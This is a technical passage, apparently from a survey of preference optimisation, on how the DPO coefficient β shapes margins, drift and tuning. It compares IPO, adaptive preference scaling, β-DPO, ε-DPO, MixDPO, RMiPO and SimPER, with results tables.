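A β of 0.01 is roughly 900 times the higher threshold, so with AdamW the dead zone is far below normal settings, and β mainly affects the margin at which the loss flattens. Developers who use SGD can keep the initial steps the same size by changing the learning rate in inverse proportion to β, which is usually unnecessary with AdamW.

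### Why the loss cannot select β

Developers can't choose β by comparing losses on held-out data, as they often do for other training settings, because the DPO loss depends only on the product β·Δ. The same policy, with a margin Δ of 100 on some comparison, has a loss of 0.644 at β = 0.001, 0.313 at β = 0.01 and 0.00005 at β = 0.1.

Very different policies can also have the same loss. In the earlier example of reward models with 75% accuracy, the loss was lowest when every gap was ln 3. In DPO, β·Δ replaces the gap, so two policies with that accuracy reach the same lowest loss when their margins Δ are about 110 for β = 0.01 and about 11 for β = 0.1. A low loss therefore shows only that the margins suit the chosen β, whether or not that β was a good choice.

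Kruzhilov demonstrated the problem by comparing two SGD runs of Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback. One run had half the β and twice the learning rate of the other, so the product of β and the learning rate was the same in both. The table gives averages over four random seeds.

| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Held-out DPO loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL divergence per token (nats) | 0.81 | 0.28 |
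| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| IFEval, prompts with every instruction followed | 78.2% | 79.8% |

The loss curves were nearly identical throughout training, but one policy drifted about three times as far and had an AlpacaEval win rate 14 points lower. That policy also scored lower on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions, but the difference was smaller. The AlpacaEval judge was Qwen2.5-14B, so these win rates aren't comparable with published scores that used another judge.

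The losses match because both runs slow down at about the same value of β·Δ, which the run with β = 0.01 reaches at twice the margin. In similar pairs of runs, the KL divergence differed about tenfold on HelpSteer3 and six- to eightfold for Ministral-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. However, the losses don't always match. On HH-RLHF, a noisier dataset, the held-out losses of such a pair differed by up to 0.03.

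Kruzhilov also compares runs with a loss that doesn't contain β:

−log σ(log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)).

This measure puts all the runs on one scale, but it tracks how well the policy separates the two responses, not whether it writes better ones. In the HelpSteer3 sweep, the measure was lowest near β = 0.003, where the policy had drifted from the reference model by about 1 nat per token. Developers therefore still need to measure KL divergence and answer quality directly.

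### The centred-softplus loss

Kruzhilov proposes removing β from the step size by using the loss

(1/β)·ln((1 + e^(−β·Δ))/2).

This is the DPO loss minus ln 2, divided by β. Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number don't change which policy has the lowest loss. The name comes from the softplus function, ln(1 + e^x), and "centred" means the loss is zero when the margin is zero.

The slope is now −σ(−β·Δ), which starts at −1/2 for every β. If training stops when the size of this slope falls to t, the margin is

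Δ = (1/β)·ln((1 − t)/t).

The margin is inversely proportional to β. As β approaches zero, the loss becomes the straight line −Δ/2, which keeps falling as the margin Δ grows, so training always favours a larger margin. Kruzhilov found that training was less stable at this limit than at any positive β.

The new loss makes differences in drift easier to see. In a three-epoch version of the UltraFeedback experiment, the final training losses were −17.5 at β = 0.01 and −9.0 at β = 0.02, whereas the ordinary DPO losses were nearly equal. But the policy with the lower loss had drifted further, so a lower loss doesn't imply a better policy.

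With SGD, the centred loss takes the same steps as ordinary DPO if its learning rate is β times DPO's. Kruzhilov matched the rates this way on HelpSteer3 at β = 0.01, with eight seeds per method. The length-controlled win rate was 55.5% for the centred loss and 54.7% for DPO, and no measure on either AlpacaEval 2 or IFEval differed significantly. This was expected, since the matched methods are the same algorithm apart from numerical error. The result confirms the algebra, and Kruzhilov doesn't claim a performance gain.

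The centred loss would make tuning easier, because developers could keep one learning rate while varying β. However, the choice of β still matters. On UltraFeedback, with the centred loss and a single learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the win rate was 49.4% at β = 0.01 and 63.4% at β = 0.02. This 14-point difference is the same as before, so it doesn't come from β's effect on the initial step size. With AdamW, which already cancels most of that effect, the main benefit is a more informative loss curve.

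All this evidence comes from one author's experiments on models with 2.7 to 4 billion parameters. The experiments used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. For Qwen3-4B, these matrices had only 33 million parameters. The same peak and thresholds may not apply when developers train every weight of a larger model.

### When all the annotators agree

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes another case in which β doesn't restrain the policy. If every annotator prefers A to B, the reward gap that best fits their preferences is infinite, so the optimal policy never produces B, however large β is.

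The restraint from β weakens even before the votes are unanimous. The best margin is the log-odds of the votes divided by β, so raising agreement from 99% to 99.99% doubles the margin, as halving β would. Azar and colleagues object that small changes near 100% count as much as large changes around 50%. For example, a rise from 99% to 99.6% adds about as much to the log-odds as a rise from 50% to 73%.

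Unanimous labels are common when only a few annotators label each pair. If 80% of all annotators would prefer A, three randomly chosen annotators will all pick it 51% of the time. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) likewise concludes that, with a single label per pair, the policy overfits however strong the KL penalty is.

Azar and colleagues suggest that this problem is less severe in two-stage RLHF because developers don't fit the reward model completely. Regularisation keeps its reward gaps finite, so the KL penalty can still restrain the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

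This argument concerns the optimum, but DPO training stops before reaching it. Under Kruzhilov's formula, a pair with one label reaches a margin of 51 at β = 0.1 and t = 0.0006, whereas the margin at the optimum is infinite. The length of training, the learning rate and β therefore all limit how far the policy moves.

### A finite target margin

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues propose, makes the limit part of the objective. IPO replaces the log-odds with the preference probability itself, which can't exceed 1. The policy maximises

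(average probability of beating a response from the dataset) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This resembles PAR, the bounded reward that Fu and colleagues use with PPO, but IPO needs no reward model. Its loss for each comparison is

(Δ − 1/(2β))².

When every label favours A over B, the IPO loss is lowest at a margin of 1/(2β), and a larger margin raises it again. If 10% of the labels favour B, the best margin falls to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times 1/(2β). In general, if a share p of annotators prefer A, the best margin is (p − 0.5)/β. The table compares DPO and IPO at β = 0.1.

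| Annotators who prefer A | Best margin with DPO | Best margin with IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 11 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

DPO's best margin is at least four times as large as IPO's in every row, so the same β is much stricter in IPO. Developers who switch methods should not carry over their old β.

β also has a more predictable effect in IPO. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* shows that IPO is equivalent to linear regression for a simplified policy whose log-probabilities depend linearly on its parameters. The regression's fitted parameters are proportional to 1/β.

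The coefficient still affects the step size, though, and the direction of the effect depends on how developers write the loss. With the version above, the initial slope is −1/β, so a smaller β makes the first steps larger, as Kruzhilov points out. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the loss as (β·Δ − 1/2)². This has the same optimum, but its initial slope is −β, so a smaller β makes the first steps smaller. At β = 0.01, the two initial slopes differ by a factor of 10,000, so with SGD, a learning rate that suits one version would be useless for the other.

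IPO's optimum also depends on which responses are in the dataset. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) includes this dependence in its formula for the optimal policy. The paper uses β for the inverse of the KL coefficient, but here β is the coefficient itself. Suppose that 90% of annotators prefer A to B and that everyone prefers both to C. If the dataset contains A and B equally often and no C, A beats a random response 70% of the time and B 30%, so the best margin between them is 0.4/β. If 98% of the responses are C and the rest are split evenly between A and B, A wins 99.4% of the time and B 98.6%. The best margin falls to 0.008/β, even though annotators' preferences between A and B are the same.

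The evidence that IPO works better is limited. The survey reports that DPO overfitted in Azar and colleagues' small synthetic experiment and that IPO could avoid this. But *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) found that training on HH-RLHF with either method clearly reduced performance on one common-sense test and two mathematics tests. A limit on the margin can't prevent such losses by itself, because it restricts only the difference between two log-ratios. Both responses can still become much less likely together, and the limit doesn't cover text outside the dataset.

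### How far does the best β move?

In *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, Dong (2025) varied β for Selective-DPO, which counts only the 40% of tokens that its scoring rule ranks most important. The policy had 0.5 billion parameters and the reference model had 10 billion.

| Test | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 18.6% | 22.5% | 21.8% | 19.7% | 17.9% |
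| MT-Bench | 7.15 | 7.34 | 7.28 | 7.19 | 7.06 |

β = 0.01 gave the best scores on both Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, which scores multi-turn conversations. A tenfold change in either direction lowered the Arena-Hard score by about four points. Doubling β from 0.01 to 0.02 made little difference, whereas the same change raised the win rate by 14 points in Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback runs.

The two results don't measure how the best β varies with model size. Dong's margin leaves out most of the tokens, and its reference model isn't the initial policy, so the margin doesn't start at zero. Kruzhilov measured win rates at only two values of β on UltraFeedback, so the best value could be higher than 0.02.

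Wu and colleagues provide cleaner evidence about the effect of data, although their experiments date from 2024. They trained Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on two versions of HH-RLHF. One contained the original pairs, whose responses are often similar in quality. The other kept the chosen responses but replaced the rejected ones with output from a small language model, which widened the difference in quality.

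On the original pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. On the pairs with larger differences, a higher β tended to raise the win rate. The two sets of pairs differed only in their rejected responses, so the best β depends on the pairs as well as the model.

Wu and colleagues explain this as overfitting to pairs that are too easy to tell apart. The formula for the best margin also supports using a larger β for easy pairs. If annotators would agree 99% of the time on the easy pairs and 75% on the original ones, the log-odds are about four times as large for the easy pairs, so β would have to increase by the same factor to keep the same margin. When Wu and colleagues mixed the two kinds of pair in equal numbers, the pattern was less clear, and they concluded that a single fixed β might not suit real datasets.

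## Can each comparison have its own scale?

DPO applies one β to every comparison, and ordinary reward-model training applies one label temperature. Yet pairs differ in how clearly one response beats the other, and in Wu and colleagues' experiments the best β differed between easy and hard pairs. Several methods therefore let the scale vary between comparisons or batches. The labels can't show whether a split vote comes from a small reward gap or from a hard judgment, so each method must assume which pairs should get a larger scale.

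### Adaptive preference scaling

Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give every comparison its own pair scale, τ. (The Bayesian reward model by Hong, Tang and Wang is separate work.) The loss for one comparison is

−τ·log σ(gap/τ) + ρ·τ,

where τ must stay between a lower and an upper bound, and ρ is a setting shared by all comparisons. The algorithm picks the τ that makes this loss smallest, updates the reward model, and then discards τ. Policy training uses only the reward.

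At τ = 1 this is the ordinary logistic loss plus a constant, and at any other fixed τ it has the same form as Kruzhilov's centred-softplus loss with β = 1/τ. A larger τ stretches the curve, so increasing the gap keeps lowering the loss noticeably over a wider range. Both τ and the label temperature divide the gap, but the label temperature should be high for noisy labels, whereas Hong and colleagues want a large τ for clear preferences.

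The loss comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case among all data distributions close to the observed one. Here the "distribution" is a split of weight within a single comparison, with a share p on the term −gap and the rest on zero. The loss is the maximum over p of

−p·gap − τ_min·KL(p), subject to KL(p) ≤ ρ₀,

where KL(p) measures how far the split is from even and τ_min is the lower bound on τ. Without the limit ρ₀, and with τ_min = 1, the maximum is the ordinary logistic loss minus ln 2. In that case p shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, and the loss flattens. The limit stops p from shrinking too far, so the loss goes on falling. Turning the limit into a penalty adds a Lagrange multiplier to τ_min, and their sum is τ. The worst-case share is then p = σ(−gap/τ). Putting it back gives the loss above, apart from a constant, with ρ = ρ₀ −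 ln 2.

Finding the best τ is easy because the loss is convex in τ. Its slope with respect to τ is H + ρ, where H is the entropy of the predicted preference, −q·ln q − (1 − q)·ln(1 − q), with q = σ(gap/τ). A Newton step divides this slope by the curvature and subtracts the result from τ:

τ_new = τ − (H + ρ)/(gap²·q·(1 − q)/τ³).

The algorithm starts at τ = 1 and moves any value outside the bounds back to the nearest bound. For a gap of 2 and ρ = −0.5, the first three steps give 1.32, 1.43 and 1.44, and the last is correct to two decimal places. Hong and colleagues used three steps for robots and five for language models, which adds almost no computation to training.

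### A threshold at 80% agreement

Suppose a share P of annotators prefers A to B. Hong and colleagues prove that the best τ is its upper bound if the entropy of the votes is below −ρ, and its lower bound if the entropy is above −ρ. The best reward gap between A and B is then τ·ln(P/(1 − P)).

With bounds of 0.1 and 5 and ρ = −0.5, the threshold is about 80% agreement. The last column of the table shows a variant of the loss, explained below, with ρ₀ = 0.1.

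| Annotators who prefer A | Gap with the ordinary loss | Gap with adaptive scaling | Gap with the quadratic variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| 79% | 1.32 | 0.13 | 1.19 |
| 81% | 1.45 | 7.25 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 10.99 | 4.04 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 22.98 | 14.6 |

If two more annotators in a hundred vote for A, the gap can rise from 0.13 to 7.25. When the gap is between 0.14 and 6.9, τ lies strictly between its bounds and the algorithm keeps gap/τ at about 1.39. Each vote for A then pulls the gap up with a force of 0.2, and each vote for B pulls it down with a force of 0.8. If 90% of annotators vote for A, the upward pull is 0.18 and the downward pull is 0.08, so the gap grows until τ reaches its upper bound. If 60% vote for A, the pulls are 0.12 and 0.32, so the gap shrinks until τ reaches its lower bound.

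Adaptive scaling can change the policy drastically. In the running example with λ = 1, a 90% preference moves the odds of A against B from 1:1 to 9:1 with the ordinary loss and to about 59,000:1 with adaptive scaling. A 60% preference moves them to 1.5:1 with the ordinary loss and 1.04:1 with adaptive scaling. With adaptive scaling, nearly all the policy's drift would therefore occur on prompts with a clear winner.

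### What τ responds to

The algorithm computes τ from the reward model's current gap, not from vote shares. With the settings above, τ is 0.72 times the size of that gap until it reaches a bound. Two comparisons with the same gap therefore always have the same τ and the same loss, so adaptive scaling gives the reward model no extra information about how strongly annotators feel. It amounts to one new loss curve for all comparisons, flatter than the logistic curve at small positive gaps and steeper at large ones.

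In Hong and colleagues' robot experiments, a program labelled the pairs by ranking them on the ground-truth reward, so every label was correct and agreement was in effect 100%. According to the theorem, every τ should then reach the upper bound. On one task, only about 60% of the τ values did, and about 10% were at the lower bound, because the network still gave some pairs small gaps.

They also report that τ rises with the true reward difference. The formula would produce this pattern for any reward model that has learned roughly the right reward differences, so the pattern isn't independent evidence that τ measures the strength of a preference.

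### Results on simulated robots

The robot experiments used three tasks from the physics simulator PyBullet, in which a simulated body (HalfCheetah, Ant or Hopper) learns to move. Hong and colleagues alternated between training a small reward network on comparisons and training the policy with PPO, for 3 million time steps and with ten random seeds. Each comparison was between two single moments of movement.

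The training settings were selected using two rules. The first picks the settings whose policy earned the highest ground-truth return. The second picks the reward model with the highest preference accuracy and uses whatever policy it produces, as developers must when they can't measure the ground truth.

| Task | Loss | Return, selected by return | Return, selected by accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
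| HalfCheetah | ordinary | 2,724 | 2,621 | 3.8% |
| HalfCheetah | adaptive | 2,875 | 2,865 | 0.4% |
| Ant | ordinary | 2,918 | 2,751 | 5.7% |
| Ant | adaptive | 3,177 | 3,009 | 5.3% |
| Hopper | ordinary | 1,325 | 745 | 44% |
| Hopper | adaptive | 1,692 | 1,135 | 33% |

The adaptive loss gave a higher return on every task under both rules. The accuracy of the reward models behind the best policies differed by at most a percentage point between the two losses, so accuracy alone would not have shown the improvement.

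Hong and colleagues also claim that the adaptive loss makes accuracy a more reliable guide to policy quality, which would let developers tune the reward model without training a policy each time. The evidence for this is weaker. On Ant, the relative drops in return are nearly equal for the two losses, and on Hopper, selecting by accuracy still reduced the return by a third. When they repeated the experiment with comparisons between 25-step segments, the return fell more with the adaptive loss than with the ordinary one on HalfCheetah (3.0% against 0.4%), though less on Ant and Hopper.

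The adaptive loss also had the advantage of a larger search for settings. For HalfCheetah and Ant, the listed options allow 12 combinations with the ordinary loss and 72 with the adaptive one, and the best of 72 noisy results tends to look better than the best of 12. This advantage can't easily explain the 28% improvement on Hopper, where there were 3 combinations with the ordinary loss and 18 with the adaptive one, but it could account for part of the 6% improvement on HalfCheetah.

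For Ant and Hopper, the best policy came from capping τ at 1, its value in the ordinary loss, so the adaptive loss never pushes clear pairs further apart than the ordinary loss would. The improvement on these tasks must come from weaker pressure on small gaps, or from the different learning rates and numbers of epochs that the search selected.

### Results with language models

The same idea works in DPO, with the log-ratio margin Δ replacing the reward gap. The loss becomes −τ·log σ(Δ/τ) + ρ·τ, so 1/τ replaces β. Hong and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B this way on Reddit summaries and on HH-RLHF dialogues. A Claude model compared the responses with those of the model before preference training, and a response won only if Claude chose it in both orders of presentation.

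Their version had the highest win rate on both tasks, ahead of DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF, a method that stops widening the gap once it reaches a set size. When they selected the models by preference accuracy, their version beat DPO by a wide margin. But each result comes from a single random seed, and they again allowed four times as many combinations in the search for the new method as for DPO.

It is unclear which model was the judge. Hong and colleagues' June 2024 preprint names Claude 2, while the version published at the NeurIPS conference names Claude 3. Yet both versions report the same dialogue win rates, 53.38% for DPO and 56.00% for the quadratic variant. With 800 test prompts, this 2.6-point difference could also be due to chance. The robot results in the two versions agree.

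Two examples show how strongly the adaptive version of DPO separates clear comparisons from unclear ones. In the clear comparison, the rejected summary repeats the word "obnoxiously" over and over, while in the unclear one, the two summaries are nearly the same. The learned reward gap was about 3 times as large for the clear comparison as for the unclear one with DPO, and nearly 1,000 times as large with the adaptive version.

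Human confidence had a much smaller effect. Annotators of the summaries had rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and the average τ rose with these ratings but stayed between roughly 3.0 and 3.6 when the upper bound on τ was 4.

### Is adaptive scaling easier to tune?

Adaptive scaling adds three settings to reward training: ρ and the two bounds. Hong and colleagues kept the lower bound at 0.1, tuned the upper bound, and needed a careful grid search for ρ. They found smaller values of ρ often worked better.

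The value of ρ sets the level of agreement at which a preference counts as clear. The values tested for ρ₀ ranged from 0.05 to 0.5. The threshold is about 66% agreement at 0.05, 72% at 0.1, 87% at 0.3 and 95% at 0.5, so a pair with 80% agreement gets the largest possible τ at one setting and the smallest at another.

The bounds set the reward scale. If both bounds double, the best reward model's rewards double and so does the loss, but the model is otherwise the same. Changing the upper bound therefore also changes the size of the rewards and, if the KL coefficient is fixed, how far the policy drifts.

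The quadratic variant replaces ρ·τ with ρ₀·τ² − τ·ln 2 and needs no upper bound. The best τ is then

(ln 2 − entropy of the votes)/(2ρ₀),

or the lower bound if that is larger. This removes the sudden jump, as the table of gaps shows. It also makes ρ₀ the new scale setting, since halving ρ₀ doubles every τ above the lower bound. On Ant the variant's return was 3,117, between the ordinary loss and the original adaptive one.

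### β-DPO

Wu and colleagues adjust β during DPO training. For each comparison they compute M = β₀·Δ, where β₀ is the usual fixed coefficient, so M is the reward gap implied by the current policy. The obvious rule would give each comparison

β = β₀·(1 + α·(M − M₀)),

where M₀ is a running average of M and α controls the strength of the adjustment. With β₀ = 0.1, α = 0.6 and M₀ = 1, a comparison with M = 2 gets a β of 0.16 and one with M = 0.5 gets 0.07.

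This rule made training unstable, so β-DPO applies the formula to the batch's average M and uses the resulting β for the whole batch. It also keeps only 80% of the comparisons in each batch, chosen at random with a preference for those with M near M₀. Wu and colleagues regard a very high M as a sign that the model has little left to learn from a comparison, and a very low M as a sign that the comparison is labeled wrong.

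On HH-RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge, both parts helped.

| Method | Win rate, Pythia-410M | Win rate, Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| DPO with batch-level β | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| DPO with filtering | 29.0% | 53.4% |
| β-DPO (both) | 30.2% | 57.1% |

Wu and colleagues compared adjusting β for each comparison with adjusting it for each batch, using mixtures of their original and easier HH-RLHF pairs. When the easier pairs made up 10% of the data, the win rate was 50.2% for DPO, 49.2% with a separate β for each comparison and 57.7% with a β for each batch. When they made up 40%, the win rates were 29.2%, 16.8% and 34.9%, respectively.

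The paper attributes this to outliers, which get extreme values of β. A more specific problem is that, with α = 0.6, the formula makes β negative for any comparison with M more than 1.67 below the average. Unless the code sets a floor on β, each such comparison trains the policy to prefer the rejected response.

Averaging over a batch largely prevents this because it makes the adjustment much smaller. The average of 64 independent values of M has one-eighth the standard deviation of a single value. The batch-level version may work better simply because it adapts less. It also can't treat clear and unclear pairs in the same batch differently, since they all share one β.

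β-DPO keeps β₀ and adds α, the share of data to keep and the speed of the running average. Wu and colleagues say that the method is insensitive to the share, but in their own tests the best filtering ratio was 0.3 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 0.5 for the smallest one. The best α lay between 0.6 and 1.0. The running average does save some work. With a fixed M₀, the win rate ranged from 53.2% to 56.8% depending on the value, compared with 57.1% for the running average.

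### ε-DPO

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* proposes ε-DPO, which adjusts β for each comparison. It estimates how the policy would score the responses if β were slightly lower or higher by mixing the scores of the current policy and the reference, as in decoding-time realignment. If the preferred response's lead grows steadily as β falls, the method uses the lower β for that comparison, and if the lead grows steadily as β rises, it uses the higher one. Otherwise, it leaves β unchanged.

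The rule doesn't assume that clear pairs need a larger or smaller β. It also limits each change to a small step, which avoids the extreme values that β-DPO's per-comparison formula can produce. Developers still have to choose the starting β and the step size, ε, and keep a reference policy in memory.

### A distribution of β across annotators

Annotators can differ in how sharply they distinguish between responses even when they agree on which is better. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, model this with a method from economics called mixed logit. They treat β as a random quantity and train with

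−log E[σ(β·Δ)],

where the average runs over a distribution of β. Training adjusts the distribution along with the policy.

Letting the scale vary between comparisons addresses the earlier problem of careful and hasty annotators, where a single label temperature made a threefold difference between true gaps look about twofold. In DPO with λ = 0.1, the two groups correspond to β = 0.2 and β = 0.05. A model that averages over these two values fits the votes in that example with margins of 10 and 30, which is the correct ratio. A single β of 0.1 gives margins of 11 and 23.

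The method doesn't use annotators' identities, so it can't estimate how careful each one is. It draws a new β for each comparison from the same distribution. This changes the shape of the shared loss but, unlike the other methods, doesn't compute a scale from the pair.

Learning the distribution also brings back the scale problem, because multiplying every β by c and dividing every margin by c leaves the loss unchanged. The labels therefore can't determine the average β, and its final value depends on where training starts and on the learning rate for β. Imai and colleagues tried three such learning rates and focused on the middle one.

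The experiments used two models and three training datasets. PRISM has more than 1,500 annotators and includes controversial prompts, Community Alignment covers different cultures, and HH-RLHF has a narrower pool of annotators. The table gives each win rate against the model before preference training, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The lognormal and gamma versions use different families of distributions for β.

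| Dataset | Model | DPO, β = 0.1 | Lognormal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

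The lognormal version did at least as well as DPO everywhere, but only its improvement on PRISM with Pythia was statistically significant. The gamma version had the largest gains but lost 11 and 17 points on HH-RLHF. Imai and colleagues say that the distribution narrows when preferences are uniform, so the method behaves like ordinary DPO. Narrowing alone should have made the gamma version match DPO on HH-RLHF, but the average β also fell on that dataset, which loosens the restraint on the policy and may explain the losses.

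A shift in the average β could also explain some of the gains. The DPO baseline used β = 0.1 without tuning, and a different fixed β might have done better. A lower average β could also help explain the larger preference margins that Imai and colleagues report for groups of annotators, such as those grouped by age or education, since lowering β tends to raise margins for everyone.

They also propose the variance of β as a measure of how much a dataset's preferences vary in strength. The variance was lowest on HH-RLHF, but so was the average. If every β halves, the variance falls to a quarter of its value even though annotators differ as much as before. The standard deviation divided by the average would be a better measure.

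Developers have to choose the family of distributions, its starting values and the learning rate for β. For the lognormal version, they also have to choose how many random samples to draw per update; the experiments used 16. The lognormal version took 2% longer to train than DPO, and the gamma version took 10% longer.

### Adaptive margins

Other methods subtract a margin γ inside the logistic function instead of changing the factor in front of Δ. SimPO, a 2024 method without a reference policy, uses

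−log σ(β·a − γ),

where a is the preferred response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected response's. A margin adds to the target where β divides it. If 90% of annotators prefer A, the best value of β·a is 2.2 with γ = 0 and about 3.1 with γ = 1.

Developers can give each comparison its own margin. DPO with an offset (Amini et al., 2024) sets a larger margin when one response is much better than the other. α-DPO (2025) changes the margin during training, using an implicit reference model.

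Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, set smaller margins for clear pairs. Their method, RMiPO, measures how much the prompt raises the probability of a response:

PMI(y|x) = log(π(y|x)/π(y)),

where π(y) is the response's probability without the prompt. This pointwise mutual information is low for stock phrases such as "That's a great question", which are likely after almost any prompt. If D is the preferred response's PMI minus the rejected response's, the margin is

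γ = γ_min + (γ_max − γ_min)·exp(−max(0, D)).

The margin is at its maximum when D is zero or negative, and it shrinks as the preferred response becomes more specific to the prompt. At D = 1, the margin is 37% of the way from its minimum to its maximum, and at D = 3 it is only 5% of the way. Log-probabilities of whole responses often differ by many nats, so unless the code divides D by length, most margins would be close to the minimum or maximum.

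β moves the optimum when annotators disagree. With γ = 0 and a 90% preference, the best a is ln 9 divided by β, so doubling β halves it. Liao and colleagues adapt γ but leave β fixed because, they argue, β only rescales the gradient and doesn't move the optimum. In their own DPO tests, however, MT-Bench scores varied sharply with β, and at some values the trained model scored below the one it started from.

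RMiPO therefore still has three settings: β and the two limits on the margin. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduces the need to retune for each task, not the number of settings, and that β must be in a reasonable range.

### SimPER

SimPER (2025) has no β, no margin and no reference policy. For each response it computes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the inverse of the perplexity, and it maximises

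(geometric mean for the preferred response) − (geometric mean for the rejected response).

Both means lie between 0 and 1, so the objective can't grow without limit. It also pushes a rejected response down less as that response's mean approaches zero, much as the logistic loss flattens at large margins.

Removing the coefficient still leaves an assumption about scale. If a share P of annotators prefers A, the average objective is 2P − 1 times the difference between the two means. Any majority, whether 51% or 99%, therefore leads to the same optimum, and its size affects only the speed of training. The objective doesn't limit how far the policy drifts from its starting point, so the limit has to come from the learning rate and the length of training.

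### How the methods compare

Liao and colleagues tested most of these methods on two language models. They used two versions of each model: a base version, which they first trained on example answers, and a released instruction-tuned version. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral-7B Base | Mistral-7B Instruct | Llama-3-8B Base | Llama-3-8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
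| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |
| β-DPO | 15.7% | 23.6% | 23.5% | 43.4% |
| α-DPO | 21.0% | 32.3% | 24.6% | 46.6% |
| ε-DPO | 22.0% | 35.6% | 26.0% | 46.4% |
| SimPER | 22.4% | 37.8% | 25.2% | 48.5% |
| RMiPO | 22.3% | 38.1% | 25.2% | 49.1% |

RMiPO and SimPER are within 0.6 points of each other in every column, which is too close to rank them on a test of about 800 prompts. RMiPO's elaborate rule for each comparison therefore did no better here than SimPER's loss, which has no coefficient. ε-DPO beat plain DPO by 6 to 9 points, which is the best evidence that choosing β separately for each comparison can help.

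Whether β-DPO improves on DPO depends on which DPO score is used as the baseline. For Mistral-7B Instruct, Wu and colleagues report 21.0% for DPO and 23.6% for β-DPO. Liao and colleagues give the same 23.6% for β-DPO but 26.8% for DPO, which would make β-DPO worse than DPO.

RMiPO took about 6.75 hours to train, compared with 6.2 for SimPO, 6.9 for SimPER, nearly 8 for DPO, β-DPO and ε-DPO, and 10 for α-DPO. RMiPO is faster than DPO mostly because it drops the reference policy, as SimPO and SimPER also do.

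| Method | What sets the scale or margin | Settings that remain |
|---|---|---|
| adaptive preference scaling | the current reward gap | ρ, lower bound, upper bound |
| β-DPO | the batch's average implied reward gap | β₀, α, share of data kept, speed of the running average |
| ε-DPO | the effect of small changes in β | starting β, ε |
| MixDPO | one distribution for all comparisons | family, starting values, learning rate for β |
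| RMiPO | the difference in mutual information | β, two limits on the margin |
| SimPER | nothing specific to the pair | learning rate and length of training |

### Should clear-cut pairs get more room or less?

Adaptive preference scaling and β-DPO treat clear-cut pairs in opposite ways. Both measure how clear-cut a pair is by the model's own margin Δ between the two responses. In the DPO version of adaptive scaling, with bounds of 0.1 and 5 and ρ = −0.5, the effective β is 1.39/Δ, which falls from 10 to 0.2 as the margin grows from 0.14 to 6.9. This keeps widening the margin between responses that are already far apart. β-DPO instead raises β as the margin grows, to keep the policy from overfitting to those pairs.

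The contrast is less sharp in the training steps. The slope of the DPO loss has magnitude β·σ(−β·Δ), which increases with β until β·Δ reaches about 1.28. Below that point, β-DPO's higher β moves the policy faster on a clear-cut pair, even though the optimal margin is smaller.

Neither group tested its method against the other's, and the evidence for each direction is thin. On two of the three robot tasks, Hong and colleagues' best settings gave clear pairs no more room for a large reward gap than the ordinary loss does. Their language experiments did allow more room and reported higher win rates, but used one seed. Wu and colleagues' strongest evidence is that a higher β suited a whole dataset of easy pairs. When they applied the same principle to individual comparisons, the policy did worse than with plain DPO, even when a separate reward model, ArmoRM, measured the gaps. With SimPO as the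 base method, the length-controlled win rate was 53.7% with a fixed β, 49.1% with a β for each comparison and 54.9% with a β for each batch.

The right direction should depend on why annotators agree. In the example with careful and hasty annotators, the clear pair should have had about 1.5 times as much room, relative to the unclear one, as a single temperature gave it. That supports the direction of adaptive scaling, but not a jump from 0.13 to 7.25. Annotators can also agree because the rejected response is gibberish, like the summary that repeats "obnoxiously". A policy that almost never writes such text learns little about good summaries from making it even rarer, so β-DPO's caution makes more sense in that case.
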